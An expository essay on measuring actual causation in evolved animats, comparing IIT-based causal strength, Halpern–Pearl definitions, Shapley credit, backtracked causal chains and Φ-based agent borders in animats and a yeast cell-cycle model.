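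The choice of weights can change whether part of a movement's cause lies inside an animat's brain. Suppose a motor switches on when a sensor is on and a hidden unit is off, and the hidden unit never comes on during the animat's life. With equal weights, the cause of a movement is the sensor and hidden unit together, at 2 bits. With observed frequencies, the hidden unit has no alternative state, and the sensor alone guarantees the movement. Equal weights include the hidden unit, even though it was always off, because the movement would have failed if it had been on. The Halpern–Pearl versions also count the hidden unit's being off as a cause, since it is a but-for cause.

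Other accounts choose alternatives differently. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) draws them from a baseline policy, a reference way of behaving, when it divides credit among a series of actions. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, acknowledged a "serious defect" in the Halpern–Pearl definition and, to repair it, added a theory of defaults, which describes what is normal.

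Suppose an assassin decides not to poison someone's coffee, and a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway. Most people would deny that the antidote caused the victim's survival, but the original and updated versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition count it as a cause, because it would have mattered if there had been poison. Partly to handle this case, Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, in *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), developed an extension that disregards contingencies less normal than what happened, so the antidote is not a cause. In the IIT account, the case is like an OR gate with both inputs on. The absence of poison and the presence of the antidote were each enough for survival, so the cause is undetermined. A transition matrix does not record that poisoning is abnormal. Albantakis and colleagues accept such departures from ordinary judgment because they aim to explain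 mechanisms.

### Votes for the loser

Seven people vote on three candidates. Five vote for the first and two for the second, and nobody wins if there is a tie for the lead. Under the original Halpern–Pearl definition, the two votes for the second candidate are among the causes of the first candidate's victory. Suppose two of the first candidate's supporters had voted for the third candidate, making the result 3–2–2. The first candidate would still have won, but if one of the second candidate's voters had also chosen the third, the result would have been a 3–1–3 tie. Under this contingency, that voter's actual vote was necessary for the victory. The updated definition also counts the votes for the second candidate as causes, but neither definition counts votes for the loser as causes when there are only two candidates.

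In the IIT account, a vote for the second candidate is not a cause of the first candidate's win, because it lowers the first candidate's chance of winning from 0.27 to 0.18 when the other votes are averaged out. The cause is four of the five winning votes, with a strength of 1.893 bits, but which four is undetermined. If the result had been 3–2–2, the cause would have been all seven votes.

There is disagreement about whether the modified version counts votes for the loser as parts of causes. According to Albantakis and colleagues, Halpern first excluded these votes, then included them in a 2016 book. They argue that he was right the first time, and a simple count supports them in the vote of five to two. The first candidate can't lose with four votes, so at least two supporters have to switch. If two switch to the second candidate, the result is 3–4. Any two of the winning votes are therefore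 a complete cause, and the minimality condition excludes larger sets that add the loser's votes.

An animat's units are binary, like the votes in the puzzle with five voters and a complicated rule, and evolution can give them equally irregular logic. In that puzzle, the original and updated versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition count all five votes as causes, including the three cast for the other outcome. Halpern thinks the causes should be the votes of A and B, and gets this result by adding variables that record which part of the rule applied. Albantakis and colleagues reply that a model with extra variables describes a different physical system. The objection is strong for an animat, whose units are known, but their own definition leaves candidate causes tied in this case.

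They also distrust definitions that researchers revise after each counterexample, and instead derive their own from general requirements. Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, also avoids relying on intuitions about examples, but starts from how causal claims help in communicating and learning a causal model, and arrives at a different definition. *Counterfactual Spaces* notes that some authors have stopped looking for a single definition and argue for several.

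### Incomplete models, pre-emption and omission

Albantakis and colleagues assume a complete causal model. They say that exhaustive analysis is feasible only in rather small systems and that larger ones will need approximations. Computation is also a concern for the Halpern–Pearl approach, and *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025) offers approximate algorithms for it.

Pre-emption occurs when one cause acts before a backup can. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. The modified version includes a variable for whether Billy's rock hits the bottle and holds it at its actual value, a miss. The bottle then breaks only if Suzy throws. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) still uses the same example and solution. Beckers and Vennekens, in *Towards a General Framework for Actual Causation Using CP-logic*, instead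 ignore any causal law that applies only after the effect has occurred. They can also rank causes by the probability that the effect would not have occurred without each one.

Albantakis and colleagues argue that explicit time steps remove much of the problem. Either both rocks arrive at the same step, which is an ordinary tie, or Billy's arrives too late to be a candidate cause. This explains what broke the bottle at the last step, but not whose throw was responsible. Their method can link events several steps apart, but it then ignores the states in between, including which rock hit, so the two throws would look like the inputs of an OR gate and the cause would be undetermined. Albantakis and colleagues leave the role of intermediate events to future work.

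Looking back only one step can also make a movement appear to come from within when its cause is a hidden unit that merely copied a sensor one step earlier. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) similarly criticizes the measure by Janzing and colleagues for not distinguishing influence that a variable inherited from influence that originated in it.

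Accounts of causation disagree about omission, or whether something that didn't happen can be a cause. Beckers and Vennekens report that the philosopher Ned Hall argues against such causes, while their own account allows them. Albantakis and colleagues say omission is not an issue in these networks because "on" and "off" are arbitrary labels, so a unit that is off can be a cause. One of the causes of the animat's second step to the right, at time step 32, was an inactive sensor. Hall's view would exclude that sensor and any inactive hidden units, which could shift the balance between causes outside and inside the brain in either direction.

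## Scoring how far an action was caused from within

Juel and colleagues explain an animat's action, which can be standing still, by looking for the causes of the states of its two motors, M1 and M2, and of their joint state. They look for these causes among the sensors and hidden units one time step earlier. An action therefore has at most three direct causes, and fewer if the joint state has no cause of its own.

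When the animat moved right at time step 15, M1 was off and M2 was on. The analysis gives these causes, where S2 is the active sensor and B, C and D are hidden units:

| Motor state at step 15 | Cause at step 14 | α (bits) | Sensor part | Hidden part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 off | S2 on, D on | 1.415 | 0.708 | 0.708 |
| M2 on | S2 on, B off, C off | 0.415 | 0.138 | 0.277 |
| M1 off and M2 on, jointly | S2 on, B off, C off | 0.415 | 0.138 | 0.277 |

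The last two columns divide each α in proportion to the number of sensors and hidden units in the cause.

Because α is higher for rarer outcomes, the published strengths imply that M1 is off after 24 of the 64 possible input states and M2 is on after 48 of them. The strongest of the three causes is therefore the cause of M1 staying off. M1 staying off was as necessary for the movement as M2 switching on, because the animat would have stood still if both motors had switched on.

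### The same move for different causes

The other sensor, S1, is missing from the table. It was off both times, but it was among the causes of the animat's later step to the right. In the slides for a talk, *A quantitative account of agents and their actions*, Albantakis describes the comparison as "Same action, same agent, different causes".

Ordinary logic in a motor unit can produce this result. Suppose a motor switches on if S2 and D are both on, or if S1 is off and A is on. When S1 and A are off and S2 and D are on, S2 and D cause the motor to switch on, and S1 is irrelevant. If D is later off and A is on, the motor still switches on and S1 is still off, but now the cause is S1 being off and A being on. The wiring is the same in both cases, so a diagram of the connections can't show which cause applied. Scoring the animat therefore requires working out the causes of each transition before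 averaging them.

### Two ways to calculate the hidden share

Every cause in the table includes both a sensor and at least one hidden unit, so none of them is simply external or internal. Juel and colleagues divide each α by counting units. Half of the cause of M1's state is hidden, and so are two thirds of each of the other two causes. If $h_i$ is the fraction of hidden units in cause $i$, and there are $k$ causes, the hidden share of the whole action can be either of these:

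$$\text{pooled: }\frac{\sum_i \alpha_i h_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}=\frac{1.261}{2.245}=0.56,\qquad \text{averaged: }\frac{1}{k}\sum_i h_i=\frac{\tfrac12+\tfrac23+\tfrac23}{3}=0.61.$$

For direct causes, Juel and colleagues define the hidden ratio as the ratio of hidden to total causal strength "per purview". This suggests they used the averaged version, which gives 0.61. However, their definition for causal chains omits "per purview", which suggests pooling, so it is not completely clear which calculation they used.

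The two versions can differ much more than they do here. Suppose M1's state has a cause of 2 bits made up only of sensors, M2's state has a cause of 0.415 bits made up only of hidden units, and the joint state has no cause of its own. The pooled share is then 0.17 and the averaged share is 0.5. Causal strength still determines which units belong to a cause in the averaged version, but α cancels out within each purview, so a weak cause counts as much as a strong one.

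### Dividing a cause by what each unit adds

Giving every unit in a cause equal credit is a convention. Juel and colleagues did not calculate separate strengths for the sensors and hidden units within a cause because these subsets are not actual causes themselves. *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021) replaced the equal split with the Shapley value, which credits each unit with its average contribution to α.

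Take a motor that switches on when a sensor S is on and at least one of two hidden units, A and B, is on. Suppose S and A are on and B is off. Three of the eight input states turn the motor on, so the cause, S and A together, has a strength of $\log_2(8/3)=1.415$ bits. The strengths of its parts are:

$$\alpha(S)=\log_2\frac{3/4}{3/8}=1,\qquad \alpha(A)=\log_2\frac{1/2}{3/8}=0.415.$$

S adds 1 bit with or without A, so its Shapley value is 1 bit. By the same reasoning, A's is 0.415 bits. The hidden share of this cause is therefore 0.29, whereas an equal split would make it 0.5. The lower share makes sense because B could have replaced A, but nothing could have replaced S.

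The published cause of M1's state also consists of one sensor (S2) and one hidden unit (D). Its strength is 1.415 bits, but this isn't enough to determine the Shapley values. S2 and D are both on in 16 of the 24 input states that leave M1 off. If the other eight all have S2 on and D off, D's Shapley value is 0.415 bits, as A's was in the example. If they all have D on and S2 off, it is 1 bit. The hidden share of this cause could be anywhere from 0.29 to 0.71, depending on M1's logic table.

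The Shapley split is less arbitrary than the equal split because it depends on how the mechanism responds to each unit. The parts still add up to the full α, and units with interchangeable roles still get equal credit. But it requires strengths for subsets that are not actual causes, which Juel and colleagues had avoided. Some of these strengths can be negative, since a unit that is indispensable to a cause may make the outcome less probable on its own. That unit's credit then depends on whether negative values count as zero, as they do in PyPhi.

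Albantakis also changed how transition scores are combined into a score for the animat. Juel and colleagues averaged over unique transitions, so a transition that occurred once counted as much as one that occurred in every trial. Albantakis weighted each transition by how often it occurred. An animat that usually reacts directly to its sensors, but has many rare transitions with internal causes, would score higher under the earlier method.

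### Sensors, task difficulty and direct causes

Juel and colleagues expected internal units to contribute more to the actions of animats that evolved under more demanding conditions. They compared three:

| Condition | Catch | Avoid | Sensors | Populations reaching 80% fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | size 1 | size 3 | 2 | 49 of 50 |
| Hard task | sizes 1 and 4 | sizes 2 and 3 | 2 | 48 of 50 |
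| One sensor | size 1 | size 3 | 1 | 11 of 50 |

They evolved 50 independent populations of 100 animats in each condition. Average fitness was highest in the baseline condition, lower in the hard task and lowest with one sensor, so the one-sensor condition was the most difficult.

The one-sensor animats fit the hypothesis. Their actions had a higher hidden share than those of the other two groups, with more causal strength in the hidden units and less in the sensor. The causes of their actions also contained fewer units.

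The hard-task animats did not fall between the other two groups, as they should have if harder tasks simply led to more internal causation. Their causes contained more units than those of either other group, but had less hidden strength than either. Compared with the baseline animats, their causes also had less total strength and a similar hidden share.

Juel and colleagues attribute this to a difference between memory and context. Both harder conditions require more memory than the baseline. The hard task also has four block sizes instead of two, but the animat has the same few actions available. The right action therefore depends more on context, and its causes spread over more sensors and hidden units. An animat with one sensor must use memory to make up for the missing sensor, which shifts the causes of its actions towards the hidden units without spreading them as widely.

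This explanation is plausible because α falls when many input states lead to the same motor state, as happens when many different situations call for the same action. It may still take several units to guarantee that state on a particular occasion. In the published transition, the three-unit cause of M2's state is one bit weaker than the two-unit cause of M1's. Low hidden strength in the hard-task animats therefore doesn't mean that their hidden units were less involved in choosing actions.

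Still, Juel and colleagues had predicted a different result. The experiment also can't test the explanation, because the hard task increases both the demand for memory and the number of block sizes. A better test would vary one and hold the other constant.

### How strong the evidence is

By default, the one-sensor results include only animats from the 11 of 50 populations that reached 80% fitness. This is reasonable because almost all populations in the other conditions also reached 80%, and one can learn little about what the task requires from the causes of a failing animat's movements. But the resulting sample is small and selected by outcome, so the comparison describes only successful one-sensor animats and does not show that evolving with one sensor usually produces a high hidden share. In the same study's analysis of causal chains, including only the fittest one-sensor animats affected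 every measure.

More basically, removing a sensor can raise the hidden share even if the animat uses its memory in the same way. A baseline animat has up to four hidden units and two sensors that can directly affect its motors, so hidden units make up two thirds of the candidate causes. With one sensor, they make up four fifths. If causes were random selections from the available units, the expected hidden share would therefore rise from 0.67 to 0.80. Real causes are not random selections, but the observed increase should be compared with this expected one. The increase in hidden strength, measured in bits, is better evidence because having fewer sensors doesn't by itself give a hidden unit more strength.

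Juel and colleagues argue that the causal analysis reveals something the wiring does not, because causal strengths differed significantly between conditions while the density of connections to the motors barely differed. Density is the number of connections divided by the number possible. With two motors, two sensors allow four sensor-to-motor connections and one sensor allows only two. If the calculation counts only the sensors an animat has, then at equal density a one-sensor animat has half as many of these connections as a two-sensor one, and a simple count of connections would already suggest a higher hidden share.

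The argument works better for the comparison between the baseline and the hard task, where both groups have two sensors. The two groups' motors had similar connection densities, but the causes of their actions differed in strength and size. That difference must come from the logic of the units or from the states the brains passed through, neither of which appears in a wiring diagram.

Juel and colleagues estimated means and 95% confidence intervals by bootstrapping (repeatedly resampling the data), and treated groups whose intervals did not overlap as significantly different. For two groups with equally precise means, this is stricter than the usual 5% test, with a false-positive rate of roughly 0.6%. As they acknowledge, groups with overlapping intervals can still differ significantly, so the similar hidden shares of the baseline and hard-task animats are weak evidence that the two are equal.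 However, bootstrapped intervals tend to be too narrow when a sample is as small as 11, and the study compares three conditions on many measures, both of which make false positives more likely. The clearest findings are those that go in opposite directions in the two harder conditions, such as the number of units per cause, because a general effect of difficulty can't explain them.

### Later studies of animats

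Several later studies have used similar animats or the hidden share, but they don't repeat this comparison. Albantakis applied the Shapley version to 97 animats that evolved to follow paths, and found that it varied widely within each task condition rather than between conditions. Animats can evidently succeed at the same task with very different divisions between external and internal causes, so it is risky to infer a particular animat's hidden share from the difficulty of its task.

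*Phi fluctuates with surprisal* returned to an easy and a hard task. In the easy task, 34 of 50 animats became perfect players, compared with 8 of 100 in the hard one. Integrated information, Φ, followed the same general pattern as in the 2014 experiments, but the difference between the tasks was considerably smaller. This partly supports the earlier link between difficulty and integrated brains, but the study didn't test whether difficulty changes the causes of actions.

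In *How cognitive and environmental constraints influence the reliability of simulated animats*, Fischer, Mostaghim and Albantakis (2020) studied groups of up to 72 genetically identical animats that moved between two rooms. Each animat gained a point for passing through the gate and usually lost 0.075 points for each collision. Each setup had 30 independent evolution runs of 10,000 generations. In the standard setup, an animat had one sensor for walls and one for other animats. Animats with additional sensors could perform more reliably under changed conditions, without needing complex, integrated brains. This is the reverse of the one-sensor result, since better access to the world reduced the need for internal processing. Fischer and colleagues measured the brains' complexity using Φ and the number of internal mechanisms, but did not calculate the causes of individual movements.

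To apply the hidden share to these groups, a researcher would have to decide whether an animat's previous motor state counts as internal. In most of the setups, the motors feed back into the brain, so a previous movement can directly influence the next one and be part of its cause. The block-catching animats have no such feedback, so all their causes are either sensors or hidden units. The behavior of other animats would count as external, because it reaches the brain only through the sensors.

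Albantakis's comparison of autonomy measures appears among the results of a project that ran from 2021 to 2023. According to Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Measuring Causation*, the project aimed to find a formal way to distinguish freely chosen actions from others and to test it on simulated agents. *Only what exists can cause* has the same aim and proposes another quantity, $\mathcal{A}$, for how much an agent causes an action. Unlike the hidden share, $\mathcal{A}$ is meant to measure how much free will the agent exerts. The paper suggests using animats to reproduce simplified versions of the human scenarios it describes.

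## Tracing the causes of an action back in time

A hidden unit that directly causes a movement may only have copied a sensor's state from one step earlier. To find out where such causes come from, Juel and colleagues also looked for the causes of an action's causes, the causes of those, and so on. They call this backtracking, and it produces the action's causal chain.

### The backtracking procedure

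Backtracking begins with the direct causes of the two motors' states and of their joint state. One pools all the units that appear in any of these causes, each in the state it had. The pooled state then replaces the action as the thing to explain, and the following steps repeat:

1. Find the actual cause, one time step earlier, of every occurrence in the pooled state.
2. Pool the units in these causes.
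3. Stop if the causes contain only sensors, or if the search has gone back 15 time steps. Otherwise, return to the first step.

When the published animat moved right at time step 15, one cause was that S2 and D were on, and the other was that S2 was on while B and C were off. Pooling these causes gives the state at step 14 as S2 on, B off, C off and D on. (The paper prints it as S2 off, B on, C off and D on, which contradicts the causes it lists.) The next round is a search for this state's causes at step 13. S2 is a sensor and nothing inside the brain sets it, so it has no cause there. The search continues with B, C and D, which form seven occurrences (three single units, three pairs and the trio), each of which may have its own cause.

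The result is a grid with a row for each time step and a column for each unit. Each cell contains the causal strength that the unit contributed at that step. If the units in a cause share its α equally, the first row for this movement is:

| | S1 | S2 | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 14 | 0 | 0.984 | 0 | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.708 |

Juel and colleagues traced only movements late enough in a trial to have 15 earlier steps. They summarized each grid with six measures:

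- **Total strength** is the sum of all the cells.
- **Sensor strength** is the sum of the sensor columns.
- **Hidden strength** is the sum of the hidden columns.
- **Hidden share** is hidden strength divided by total strength.
- **Complexity** is the number of distinct rows.
- **Duration** is the area of the grid that the chain fills, divided by the largest possible number of sensors and hidden units (six for animats with two sensors and five for animats with one).

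Duration depends on both the length of a chain and the number of units it involves, so a chain through all six units for five steps has the same duration as a chain through two units for 15 steps. The measure is also biased toward one-sensor animats. A chain through all four hidden units for 15 steps, without any sensor, would have a duration of 12 in an animat with one sensor and 10 in an animat with two.

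### Stronger and longer chains in the harder conditions

Juel and colleagues compared animats from the last generation, again keeping only the fittest of the one-sensor group. Total, sensor and hidden strength were higher in the one-sensor and hard-task conditions than in the baseline, and so were complexity and duration. Only the one-sensor animats had a higher hidden share than the baseline. As with the direct causes, having one fewer sensor could by itself raise this share somewhat.

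The hard-task animats had weaker direct causes than the baseline animats but stronger chains, probably in part because their direct causes contained more units. Two hidden units form three occurrences, three form seven, and four form 15. Each occurrence can have its own cause, so total strength can rise steeply with the number of units.

Memory also makes chains longer. A chain can continue only while hidden units depend on other hidden units or on themselves. With four hidden units and no loops, the longest possible chain has five rows: a sensor feeds A, A feeds B, B feeds C, C feeds D, and D feeds a motor. A brain needs a loop to produce a longer chain or to keep a sensor reading for longer than that. In the published animat, C and D both feed back to themselves, and Juel and colleagues traced the causes of both its moves to the right back through 15 time steps. The direct causes, which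 are only the first row of the grid, show how many units jointly determined the action. That number probably depends on how many situations the animat has to tell apart.

Juel and colleagues conclude that chains mostly reflect demands for memory, while direct causes reflect context-dependence. Elsewhere, they suggest that the complexity and duration of chains may reflect context-dependence too. Their results fit the first interpretation better. The hard task requires the most context-dependent behavior, but the chain measures are generally highest for the one-sensor animats, followed by the hard-task animats and then the baseline.

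Ranking the conditions by difficulty gives the same order as ranking them by the density of connections among hidden units. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of memory from a general effect of difficulty, or show that tracing causal chains reveals more than examining the wiring does. The density of connections to the motors is similar across conditions, which helps rule out wiring as an explanation for differences in the direct causes. It helps less for the chains, because they run mostly through connections among hidden units. Comparing animats with equally dense hidden connections would be a better test.

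### Whether a cause of a cause is a cause

Backtracking is informative about an action only if the causes of the action's causes also help explain it. They always do if causation is transitive, meaning that whenever C causes D and D causes E, C also causes E. The philosopher David Lewis built transitivity into his definition of causation, but Beckers and Vennekens, in *The Transitivity and Asymmetry of Actual Causation*, report that almost everyone else rejects it. In one of their examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking caused the survival, but it would be absurd to say the boulder caused the survival.

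The same thing can happen in an animat. Suppose a sensor S feeds two hidden units, A and B. A copies S, B inverts it, and a motor switches on if A or B is on. The motor will be on two steps later whether S is on or off. If S is on, A switches on and B is off. A being on causes the motor to be on, with a strength of 0.415 bits, and S being on causes A to be on, with a strength of 1 bit. Backtracking therefore includes S in the chain and gives it more strength than A, although S made no difference to the motor.

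This network has the same structure as another of Beckers and Vennekens's examples, in which an engineer flips a railway switch and a train takes the left track instead of the right. The tracks meet again further on, so the train arrives either way, and intuitively flipping the switch did not cause its arrival. But Lewis had a reason for wanting causation to be transitive. Suppose a trainee assassin shoots a victim, whom his supervisor would have shot if he had not. The death does not depend on the trainee's decision to shoot, but it depends on the bullet in flight, which depends on the decision, so transitivity makes the decision a cause. Once the model includes the bullet, it has the same equations as the train example, with S as the decision, A as the trainee's bullet, B as the supervisor's shot and the motor as the death. Most people would call the trainee's decision a cause but not the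 flipping of the switch, so a definition that considers only the network and its states can't match both judgments.

Ned Hall's distinction between two kinds of causation, which Halpern and Pearl discuss, helps explain the conflict. Hall holds that causation by production is transitive, unlike causation by dependence. In the animat, a signal traveled from S through A to the motor, so S helped produce the motor's state even though that state did not depend on S. Hall also sees a tension between transitivity and allowing absences to be causes. The animat analysis allows them, so on his view we should not expect its chains to be transitive. Halpern and Pearl, whose definitions are not transitive, reply that under their definition transitivity causes problems whether or not absences count as causes.

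If one instead applies the IIT definition directly across the two steps, S is not a cause, because the motor is on for every state of S and α is zero. But this version leaves out the states in between, so the trainee's decision wouldn't count as a cause of the death either. Albantakis and colleagues acknowledge that it can't resolve some questions about transitivity.

Beckers and Vennekens propose a condition for cases like these. If E depends on D and D depends on C, then C is a cause of E only if E also depends on C. They base their account on a principle of asymmetry, which says that an event is a cause only if its absence would not also have been a cause. S violates this principle, because backtracking would still have included S in the chain if it had been off. A researcher could apply the condition to an animat by rerunning its brain with one earlier unit changed and checking whether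 the movement changes.

This problem does not arise in some networks. *Why so? or Why no?* (2009) defines causation to explain the results of database queries, and shows that its definition is transitive if the first cause can affect the outcome only through the intermediate one. Causation is also transitive in the IIT account when a motor depends on only one hidden unit and both are deterministic. The inputs that put the hidden unit in its state are then exactly the inputs that lead to the motor's state, so the two states have the same cause. Halpern gives more general conditions for definitions based on counterfactual dependence in *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to Be Transitive*. Transitivity is not guaranteed in an animat whose motors combine several hidden units with shared inputs.

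Juel and colleagues say they did not directly consider transitivity and that their approach would need refinement to determine when causes of causes are themselves causes. Their chains are therefore better understood as histories of the units that caused an action than as lists of the action's earlier causes.

### What pooling can add

Pooling discards the record of which units caused what. In the published movement, D helped cause the state of M1, while B and C helped cause the state of M2. The next round treats B and D as a pair whose joint state may have a cause of its own, even though they never appeared together in a cause of the action. If B and D share inputs, the chain can gain causal strength that has little to do with the movement.

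Each round also counts causes at full strength, however weakly they are linked to the action. Suppose a motor switches on if A or B is on, and only A is on. A is an AND gate with four inputs, all of which were on. The direct cause of the motor's state has a strength of 0.415 bits, but the cause of A's state has a strength of 4 bits. Most of the total strength then reflects how rarely A switches on, even though the motor could have come on without A.

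Another way to build a chain is to relate each earlier action to the original outcome. *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (2024) uses a definition from 2021 in which the primary cause of an outcome is the action that made it true, provided that no later action undid the outcome. An earlier action is an indirect cause if it helped make the primary cause possible, or helped create the conditions under which the primary cause had this outcome. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) uses the same definition.

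Applying this approach to an animat would mean looking for what put the brain into any state that leads to the movement, rather than what caused the exact state of the pooled units. In the example with the copying and inverting units, the relevant condition is that A or B is on. This is true whatever the state of S, so S would no longer be part of the chain. However, the definition applies to sequences of actions and would need to be adapted to a brain in which all units update at once.

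### Stored readings and the 15-step limit

A long chain of internal causes may reflect only a stored sensor reading. Suppose a hidden unit D switches on when a sensor is on and then stays on, and a motor copies D. The sensor comes on once, ten steps before the movement in question. The motor's direct cause is that D was on, with a strength of 1 bit. For the next eight steps back, the cause of D being on is that D was already on, with a strength of 0.415 bits each time. At the tenth step, the cause is the sensor, also with 0.415 bits, and the chain ends. The chain's hidden share is 0.91, although one sensor reading explains the whole sequence.

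If the sensor had come on 20 steps before the movement, the search would have stopped before reaching it. The chain would have a hidden strength of 6.8 bits, no sensor strength and a hidden share of 1. Juel and colleagues chose the limit of 15 steps to make results comparable across time steps. But a different limit would change the strength of every chain still running when it reaches the limit, and no others. The size of the differences between conditions therefore depends partly on the limit, and repeating the analysis with several limits would show how much.

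A later measure could help identify stored readings. Mayner, Juel and Tononi (2024), in *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching*, define a triggering coefficient for how far a stimulus $x$ caused an internal state $m$ some steps later:

$$t(x,m)=\frac{\log_2(p/q)}{\log_2(1/q)}.$$

Here $p$ is the probability of $m$ given $x$, and $q$ is the probability of $m$ averaged over all possible stimuli with equal weights. The coefficient is 1 if the stimulus guaranteed the state, and 0 if it did not make the state more probable. In the example with the ten-step memory, the sensor reading guaranteed that D would be on just before the movement, nine steps later, so the coefficient is 1 at that delay. The measure does not follow the intermediate links, so storing the reading for longer does not reduce the sensor's coefficient.

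Mayner and colleagues developed this measure to study perception, and applying it to an animat's actions would raise new problems. The delay is a free parameter, and they recommend choosing the value that maximizes the stimulus's effect. At any other delay in the example, the sensor was off and the coefficient is 0. A single delay also can't fully capture a memory that combines readings from different times, such as the two readings an animat needs to determine a block's direction.

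A causal chain that correctly ends at a sensor may still leave out part of the animat's own contribution. For example, an animat that keeps pace with a falling block gets the same sensor reading repeatedly because of its own movements. Backtracking treats that reading as external and stops there, because the brain's transition matrix does not include how earlier movements affect the sensor through the world. To trace that effect, a researcher would have to add the positions of the animat and the block to the network.

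## Where the agent ends and at what scale it acts

A movement can come from within an animat only if the animat has an inside. Juel and colleagues settled this in advance. In their study, "agent" means the predefined set of units that make up the animat. They acknowledge that a stricter account would have to find an agent's borders instead of assuming them, and they propose a definition with two parts. Albantakis gives a compact version in her slides, where an autonomous agent is

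- "an open system with stable, self-defined and self-maintained causal borders"
- that can perform actions caused at least partly from within.

Juel and colleagues require that actions originate causally within the system, omitting the "partly" of the looser wording. An active sensor was among the causes of the published animat's step to the right, so the step meets the looser wording but arguably not the stricter one.

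Causal strengths and causal chains deal with the second part of the definition, but the first part needs a separate calculation. As Albantakis notes in *A Tale of Two Animats*, the laws that describe how a physical system changes over time don't distinguish between an agent and its surroundings.

### Finding a border with Φ

To calculate Φ for a set of units, one holds everything outside the set in its current state as background. To find a border, one calculates Φ for every possible set and picks the set with the highest value. The slides illustrate this with a network of four gates, A to D, which form 15 sets. Φ is 0.24 for all four gates together, 1.0 for A with B and for A with C, and higher still for A, B and C together. It is zero for the other 11 sets. The border therefore runs around A, B and C, and D is part of the environment.

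Two opposing effects produce such a maximum. Leaving out a unit that interacts strongly with the others removes some of the constraints that Φ measures. Adding a unit with only a weak link to the others lowers Φ, because Φ is the smallest loss over all cuts and cutting that link loses little. This is presumably why adding D lowers the value. The border is "self-defined" because it follows from how the units interact, and no observer has to choose it.

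Most sets are easy to rule out, because Φ can be above zero only if every unit in the set can influence every other, directly or through other units in the set. Two loops with no connection between them therefore can't count as one system, since separating them loses nothing. Albantakis considers this an advantage of a causal measure, because measures of how closed a system is to outside information, or of how complex its activity is, may give similar results for two independent modules and for one unified system.

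According to IIT, the maximum is also conscious, but the search for borders doesn't depend on that claim. *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified*, for example, uses integrated information to describe autonomous agency and sets aside the inference about consciousness.

### Two brains that play equally well

*A Tale of Two Animats* compares two brains that evolved in the easiest block game and play it perfectly. In one, signals pass between units in one direction only, and Φ is zero. In the other, two hidden units also send signals to each other. These two units form a complex with an average Φ of 0.11, according to the slides.

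Someone watching either animat could say that its goal is to catch small blocks and avoid large ones. This describes the behavior perfectly, because it is the rule by which the experimenters selected the animats. Albantakis asks whether it also describes anything in the animats themselves. One way to check is to measure how much a brain's internal states $M$ reveal about features of the environment $E$, such as a block's size and direction, beyond what the sensors $S$ reveal at that moment:

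$$R = H(E:M\mid S).$$

A camera has an $R$ of zero, because everything it registers is already in its sensor. In animats, $R$ increases as they evolve, but even brains with ten hidden units reached only about 0.6 bits in a similar game. A researcher also has to choose in advance which features to look for. Albantakis therefore regards $R$ as measuring what an observer can learn from the brain, and this information need not play any causal role in the animat's behavior.

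Albantakis argues that a goal can be meaningful for a system only if it is part of the constraints that the system's units place on one another. The feed-forward brain has no units that constrain one another, and she describes it as a cascade of switches in which any border would be arbitrary. The integrated brain does have a border, but its complex contains at most three mechanisms (each hidden unit and the pair), which at best could specify something like "same" or "different". She thinks goals would require an enormous number of mechanisms, so she doesn't attribute goals to the integrated animat either. She concludes that apparently goal-directed behavior is not enough to infer agency, and that assessing whether goals are meaningful for a system itself requires understanding what the system is rather than what it does.

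The experiment shows that equal performance does not imply equal integration. The slides also give an example of equal integration with unequal performance, listing an average Φ of 1.13 both for a score of 97.7% in the hardest game and for a score of 44% in the easiest. The latter is about what an animat that never moved would get. But the conclusion about goals also depends on a premise from IIT, that only an integrated system is an entity with a perspective of its own, and no comparison of the two brains could test that premise. If having a goal just means reliably bringing about some outcome from many starting points, both animats have the same goal.

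Albantakis accepts that a feed-forward network with enough units and time steps could perform any task. She expects evolution to favor integrated brains in complex environments because they need fewer units and connections to perform the same task. This would explain why some animats evolve borders, but only as a side effect of that efficiency, since the task itself doesn't require a border.

### Borders in a model of a yeast cell

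*How causal analysis can reveal autonomy in models of biological systems* (Marshall, Kim and colleagues, 2017) applies the same method to an existing model of cell division in fission yeast. The model has nine units, each representing a protein that is either present or absent. A unit switches on if its activating inputs outweigh its inhibiting inputs by more than a threshold, switches off if the difference is below the threshold, and otherwise keeps its state. From the right starting state, the network passes through a sequence of nine states that matches the phases of cell division, and then remains in the last one.

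One unit, SK, sends signals to the others but receives none, so it can't be inside any border. The remaining eight units form 255 sets. With the network in its final state, only five of these sets had a Φ above zero, and three of them were local maxima:

| Set | Φ |
|---|---|
| All eight units | 0.431 |
| Six units (without PP and Slp1) | 0.001 |
| Three units (Cdc2/13, Ste9 and Rum1) | 0.090 |

The two smaller sets overlap with the set of eight, so only the set of eight is a complex in IIT's strict sense. Marshall and colleagues still consider the smaller sets causally relevant, especially the set of three. The network reaches its normal final state from 378 of its 512 possible starting states. Each of these three units, and no other, increases that number when held in its final state. Together, the three also push a group of four "control" units towards the states that lead the whole network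 to its normal final state. Marshall and colleagues call this self-regulation and predict that disabling all three genes in real yeast would have an effect "greater than the sum of its parts".

To check whether the border was stable, they repeated the search for the other states in the sequence. They excluded the second state because SK brings it about, so it has no possible cause among the eight units. In each of the remaining eight states, the full set of eight units was a maximum of Φ. The wiring did not guarantee this result, since in a state outside the sequence, with only SK active, the only maximum was a set of six units.

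Marshall and colleagues then analysed the network's "backbone", the smallest set of connections that still produces the same sequence. Two of the eight units lose all their outputs in the backbone, so Φ for the full set of eight is zero. The largest integrated set has six units and is a maximum of Φ in only three of the eight states. As with the two animats, the full network and its backbone perform the same function, but only the full network has a consistent border.

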